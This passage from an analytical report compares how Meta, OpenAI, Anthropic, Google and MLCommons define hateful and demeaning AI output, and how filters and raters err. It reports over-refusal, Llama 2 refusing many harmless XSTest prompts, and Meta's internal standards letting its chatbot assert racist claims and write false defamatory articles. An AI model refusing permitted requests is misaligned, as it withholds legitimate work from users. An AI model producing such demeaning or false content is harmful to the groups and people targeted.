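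Two example answers that differ by a single sentence are easy for a large workforce to apply consistently, but they help less with cases the writers did not foresee. George Fitzhugh, a Virginian who defended slavery, argued in 1854 that a Black person was a grown-up child and had to be governed as one. Corvi and colleagues class comparisons with children as dehumanising, along with comparisons with animals, diseases and objects. A worker guided only by the monkey example could have judged Fitzhugh's claim either acceptable or unacceptable under Meta's standard.

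The acceptable answer also presents an insult as a research finding. Two groups can have different average scores and still overlap widely, and an average doesn't show what caused the difference. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, shows how a chatbot can report similarly uncomfortable figures without insulting anyone. In one example, a user asks for scores by ethnicity on the SAT, an American university admissions test. A good answer gives the figures and notes that factors such as income and access to good schools influence them, while a refusal counts as a mistake.

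Meta had a separate rule for falsehoods. Its chatbot could write an article alleging that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, a claim the standards called "verifiably false", if it added that the claim was untrue. The sample answer about race had no such disclaimer. A disclaimer was not enough for sexual pictures of real people. Meta AI had to reject requests for pictures of Taylor Swift naked, and could answer a request for a topless picture by showing her holding an enormous fish instead.

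Passages that allowed chatbots to flirt with children caused the greatest outcry. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and said that the company had removed them. He told Horwitz that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about, and the company did not comment on the race example. Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* reports a broader denial, in which Meta said the examples were notes and annotations separate from its policy and had been removed. It is unclear whether these included the race example. Horwitz's account is more specific, so the example probably remained in the document at least until his report.

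Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document, and The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* notes that the company had not published it. The standards also do not show how often Meta AI gave such answers, and Horwitz, who reported on them, did not test the chatbot. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls the contents grim but also argues that internal rulebooks are some of the best evidence of how a system will behave and that companies should be more open about them.

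The best defence of Meta's exception is that people sometimes need an argument they reject, for example to prepare for a debate. That would justify a text presented as one side of an argument, but not one that ends with "That's a fact." Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Horwitz that allowing a user to post troubling material differs morally from producing it. Under the exception, Meta would have been producing new racist text through its chatbot rather than leaving up a user's post.

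### Public rules and a shared benchmark

OpenAI's public rules forbid what Meta's standards allowed. Its models must not direct slurs, insults or any other demeaning or dehumanising language at a protected group, and neither users nor businesses that build on the models can switch this rule off. The rule exempts critical, analytical or educational material that does not endorse the hatred. In one example, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The model should quote a line, identify it as propaganda and explain how it dehumanises people. Presenting the line only as a common 1930s slogan would break the rule.

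The Model Spec requires the model to answer clearly that slavery is wrong if a user asks whether it should be legal. In role play and creative work, however, the model should not impose an objective point of view, and on request it should generally argue any side of a question, including that Stalin was a good leader.

These instructions can conflict. The model should write one-sided arguments, such as a persuasive speech by a slave owner, but that speech also demeans a racial group. The educational exception requires an "objective point of view", which a first-person speech hardly has. The hate rule takes precedence, so whether the model should write the speech depends on how broadly OpenAI interprets the exception.

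OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the hate rule. OpenAI says the Model Spec is partly a target, so its rules are not evidence of what the models do.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers how people use the company's models. Users may not promote hateful behaviour or discrimination, spread misleading information about groups or events, trivialise sexual violence or generate sexually explicit content. The policy exempts openly disclosed parody, satire and fiction from its ban on impersonation, but has no general exception for history or education. The ban on promoting hatred may not need such an exception, because a teacher who asks pupils to analyse a slave trader's letter is not promoting hatred. The ban on depicting sex acts applies whatever the user's purpose, so it could affect a serious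 novelist.

The December 2024 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also bans hate speech and sexually explicit content. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. This leaves more room for historical material than Anthropic's policy does, but a user cannot tell in advance which requests will qualify.

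Developers can also test their systems against a common list of hazards. *AILuminate* (2025) introduces a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons with 12 hazard categories, including hate, defamation and sexual content. Meta based Llama Guard 3, a safety filter it released in 2024, on the MLCommons categories. The filter defines hate as responses that "demean or dehumanize people" for characteristics such as race. By that definition, it should have flagged an answer that Meta's internal standards accepted.

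None of the 12 categories in the MLCommons benchmark covers skewed patterns, such as an image generator showing housekeepers almost always as women. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) explains that, when choosing categories for an earlier version, the consortium gave priority to harms widely recognised as illegal and to those that pose heightened risks to society, such as election misinformation. A stereotype in an ordinary picture rarely meets either condition.

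*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small filter that groups the 12 hazards into seven so that each has enough training examples. It puts hate and defamation in one category, so a flag for that category does not show whether a text attacked a racial group or made a false accusation against one person.

### Words, patterns and effects

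Rules like these rest on different ideas of harm, often without stating them, and research has had the same problem. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that their reasons for studying it were often vague or inconsistent. It recommended that researchers explain which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why. An output might be harmful because it demeans people, departs from a baseline, changes what people believe or do, serves an abusive purpose, or presents a falsehood as fact.

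Corvi and colleagues base their account of demeaning content on speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed to explain what people do by speaking. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but the act the speaker performs is a request, and its effect may be that someone passes the salt. By analogy, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts that a text can perform, and harm is their effect.

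On this account, a text stereotypes a group when it treats the members as alike and as different from everyone else, and makes the shared trait a test of true membership. It demeans a group when it uses a trait to set the group apart and lower it, without making that trait a test of membership. It erases when it ignores differences that matter, for example by denying that a group exists or that it suffered.

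These definitions cover much more than insults. Praise counts as demeaning if it reduces a group to one admirable trait, such as courage in adversity, so the resilient Black heroines in the stories that Bonil and colleagues collected might be demeaning portrayals. Playing down past oppression counts as erasure, so a romance between an owner and an enslaved woman can be harmful even if it contains no slurs.

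Judging content lets a developer test a single text before anyone reads it. But Corvi and colleagues hold that a harmful text strengthens a social hierarchy as soon as a system generates it. This makes the harm almost a matter of definition, since even a sentence that nobody reads would count. Some of their categories also depend on taking a side in political disputes. They class as erasure the claim that a group should get no special treatment, which would cover many arguments against affirmative action. OpenAI, by contrast, lets a business instruct a model to oppose affirmative action.

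Comparing outputs with a baseline reveals patterns that no single output can show, such as every housekeeper in a set of Stable Diffusion images being female. The framework of Corvi and colleagues would miss such a pattern because it applies to individual acts and covers only language.

The main objection to this criterion is that whether outputs match the workforce does not by itself determine whether they are harmful. Researchers also have to explain what is wrong with the patterns they measure, as Blodgett and colleagues ask.

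Jennifer Chien and David Danks (2024) instead treat representational harm as an effect on people's minds. In Corvi and colleagues' summary, an output can change how people understand identity, cause stress through a sense of danger or lack of control, or alter how people feel about themselves and other groups. This account is closest to the ordinary meaning of harm, which requires somebody to be worse off. It also helps in choosing remedies, because a picture that misleads viewers calls for a different response from one that humiliates them.

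Evidence of such effects is scarce, however, and most of it comes from single sessions. Blodgett's 2021 list of harms includes a reduced ability to take part in public debate, and Corvi and colleagues think detecting this would require studies of people's behaviour over time. Effects also depend on the audience. An honest description of a slave auction may distress a descendant of enslaved people more than a falsely cheerful one would, so distress alone can't be a reason to remove an output.

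### Purpose and truth

Purpose and context explain why a historian may quote a slur that a bully may not use. Anthropic's policy depends heavily on purpose, as do YouTube's exceptions for documentary and artistic work. But software that checks a request can't identify who wrote it, and anyone who wants racist propaganda can say it is for a lesson. A test of purpose also misses unintended harm. Stable Diffusion depicted every housekeeper as a woman, though nobody asked it to and its developers presumably did not plan that result.

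Falsehood is probably the easiest criterion for people with different politics to share, because documents can settle many disputes about the past. The US executive order on federal AI purchases relies partly on it. The criterion doesn't cover fiction, which doesn't claim to be true, or moral claims such as "slavery was just", which no document can refute. Labelling an output as invented doesn't always remove the harm. Meta's invented story about the royal family would still humiliate a real person after readers had seen the disclaimer.

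### Five outputs compared

The criteria give different results for the five outputs in the table. The housekeeper portrait is a dignified picture of a woman, generated from a prompt that did not specify gender. In the novel, buyers at an auction inspect people as if they were cattle.

The same planter's speech, which defends slavery by claiming that enslaved people are childlike and content, appears in both rows. In the school exercise, a pupil asked for the speech to find its flaws, and a heading attributes it to a planter of the 1850s. In the other case, a user asked for the model's opinion of slavery and got the speech as a sincere answer. The erotic story is like those on the Brazilian YouTube channels.

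| Output | Content demeans | Departs from a baseline | Changes beliefs or behaviour | Abusive purpose or context | Falsehood as fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper portrait | No | Only as part of a skewed set | Perhaps, after many such pictures | No | No |
| Slave auction in a novel | The buyers' words do | One scene cannot show it | May inform or distress readers | No | No, it is fiction |
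| Planter's defence in a school exercise | Yes, in its wording | Not applicable | Probably little | No | No, the heading attributes it |
| Planter's defence as the model's own view | Yes | Not applicable | Possibly | No, the user only asked a question | Yes, about contentment |
| Erotic slavery story sold as history | Yes, by hiding coercion | One story cannot show it | Plausibly, but untested | Yes | Yes |

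The erotic story is the easiest to condemn because it fails on content, purpose and truth. Only the baseline criterion clearly counts against the portrait of the housekeeper, and the fault there lies in the whole set of pictures. A filter that blocked the portrait would make things worse by removing a real group of workers from view. The remedy has to change how often each kind of person appears.

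The planter's speech is a harder test because its wording is identical in both rows. Speech act theory can distinguish the two cases because the heading turns an assertion into a report of what somebody else believed. A filter that scored only the speech would rate them the same. If it blocked both, the pupil would lose the chance to study how slave owners justified themselves.

The truth criterion distinguishes the two versions only if the speech makes factual claims. If the planter had said only that slavery was just, a model that adopted the speech would not have stated a checkable falsehood, but most people would still think this worse than a wrong date. OpenAI's instruction to call slavery wrong covers this case by taking a moral position, which some answers require.

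The novel shows why a rule should apply to a whole work. Austin noted that a promise an actor makes on stage lacks its usual force, and the same is true of what a character says in a novel. If every passage had to condemn slavery, the author could not show how ordinary the sale seemed to the buyers. But fiction can also endorse its characters' views, and a novel that treated the auction as fair throughout would demean the people sold.

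Meta's sample answer most resembles the version of the planter's speech that the model presents as its own view. It demeans a group and presents its conclusion as fact, without a label showing that it is only an argument. Meta accepted it because the test in its standards was whether an answer went as far as dehumanising people.

No single criterion works for all five cases, but different criteria can guide different decisions. Content and context together are the best basis for judging a single text or picture. Baselines are suited to testing a whole system, and factual accuracy should apply to anything that claims to be history. Evidence about effects can help developers decide which skews to correct first.

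### Legitimate material that filters block

A filter that applies these criteria will make mistakes, and because harmful material is usually a small part of what it checks, most of what it blocks may be harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are hateful. A filter that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags one per cent of the others will block 95 hateful outputs and 999 harmless ones, so about 91 per cent of the blocked outputs will be harmless.

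Some early chatbots refused far more than one per cent of harmless requests that looked dangerous. For *XSTest* (2023), Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts with alarming words or subjects, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). With its original standing instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent and partly refused another 22 per cent. The researchers chose the prompts to provoke this error, so the figures do not show how often the model refused harmless requests in everyday use, and Meta has since replaced it. The figures are consistent with the result of Devinney and colleagues, whose version of Llama 2 refused most prompts that named a person's identity.

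Historical material can be blocked for the same reason. Midjourney's filter, for example, rejected about a quarter of Alenichev and colleagues' photographs of human zoos. OpenAI treats many needless refusals as violations of its rules, and argues that refusing to discuss a polarising event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". This is a good argument against blocking slavery as a subject, because silence would leave existing myths unchallenged. The Model Spec does not report how often OpenAI's models refuse harmless requests.

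Filters meant to reduce one kind of representational harm can increase another, omission, by removing the language of the people they are meant to protect. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a collection of web text widely used for training. Its makers had deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. This removed about 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, compared with 6 per cent of those in English associated with white speakers. Software estimated the dialects, so the shares are approximate, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

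Operators can adjust some filters to their purpose. The seven-category filter scores a text in each category and flags it when a score passes a threshold. The threshold is normally 0.5, but an operator can change it without retraining the filter. A museum could raise the threshold for hate to let visitors read a slave trader's letter. But because hate shares its category with defamation, the museum would also let through more false accusations against real people.

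### Disagreement among human raters

Developers use human judgements to train and check filters, but people disagree about what is offensive. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Maarten Sap and colleagues (2022) asked politically and demographically varied participants to rate social media posts. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A filter trained on such ratings could therefore let through insults to Black people and block ordinary posts in African American English.

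Context changes some of these judgements. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues told some raters that a tweet was probably in African American English, and those raters were less likely to call it offensive. Some disagreement that appears to be about offensiveness is therefore about what the writer meant, and better information can reduce it.

Majority voting, the usual way of combining ratings, hides the disagreement that remains. Suppose 30 per cent of people find a passage demeaning. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it demeaning about 22 per cent of the time, and a majority of 11 only about 8 per cent. Adding raters makes the label more consistent, but the minority's objection becomes less likely to affect it. This matters most when the people who object mainly belong to the group the passage describes.

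Kocur's five AI judges gave widely differing scores, so replacing people with software does not avoid the problem. Corvi and colleagues expect more precise definitions to make measurements more reliable, since current ones leave raters to rely on intuition and experience. This should help with a claim like Fitzhugh's, where a rater mainly needs to know whether comparing adults with children counts as dehumanising. It will not help with the claim that no group should get special treatment, because people can agree on its meaning and still disagree about whether it harms anyone. For such cases, developers could publish the share of each group that objected and explain why they allowed or blocked the output.
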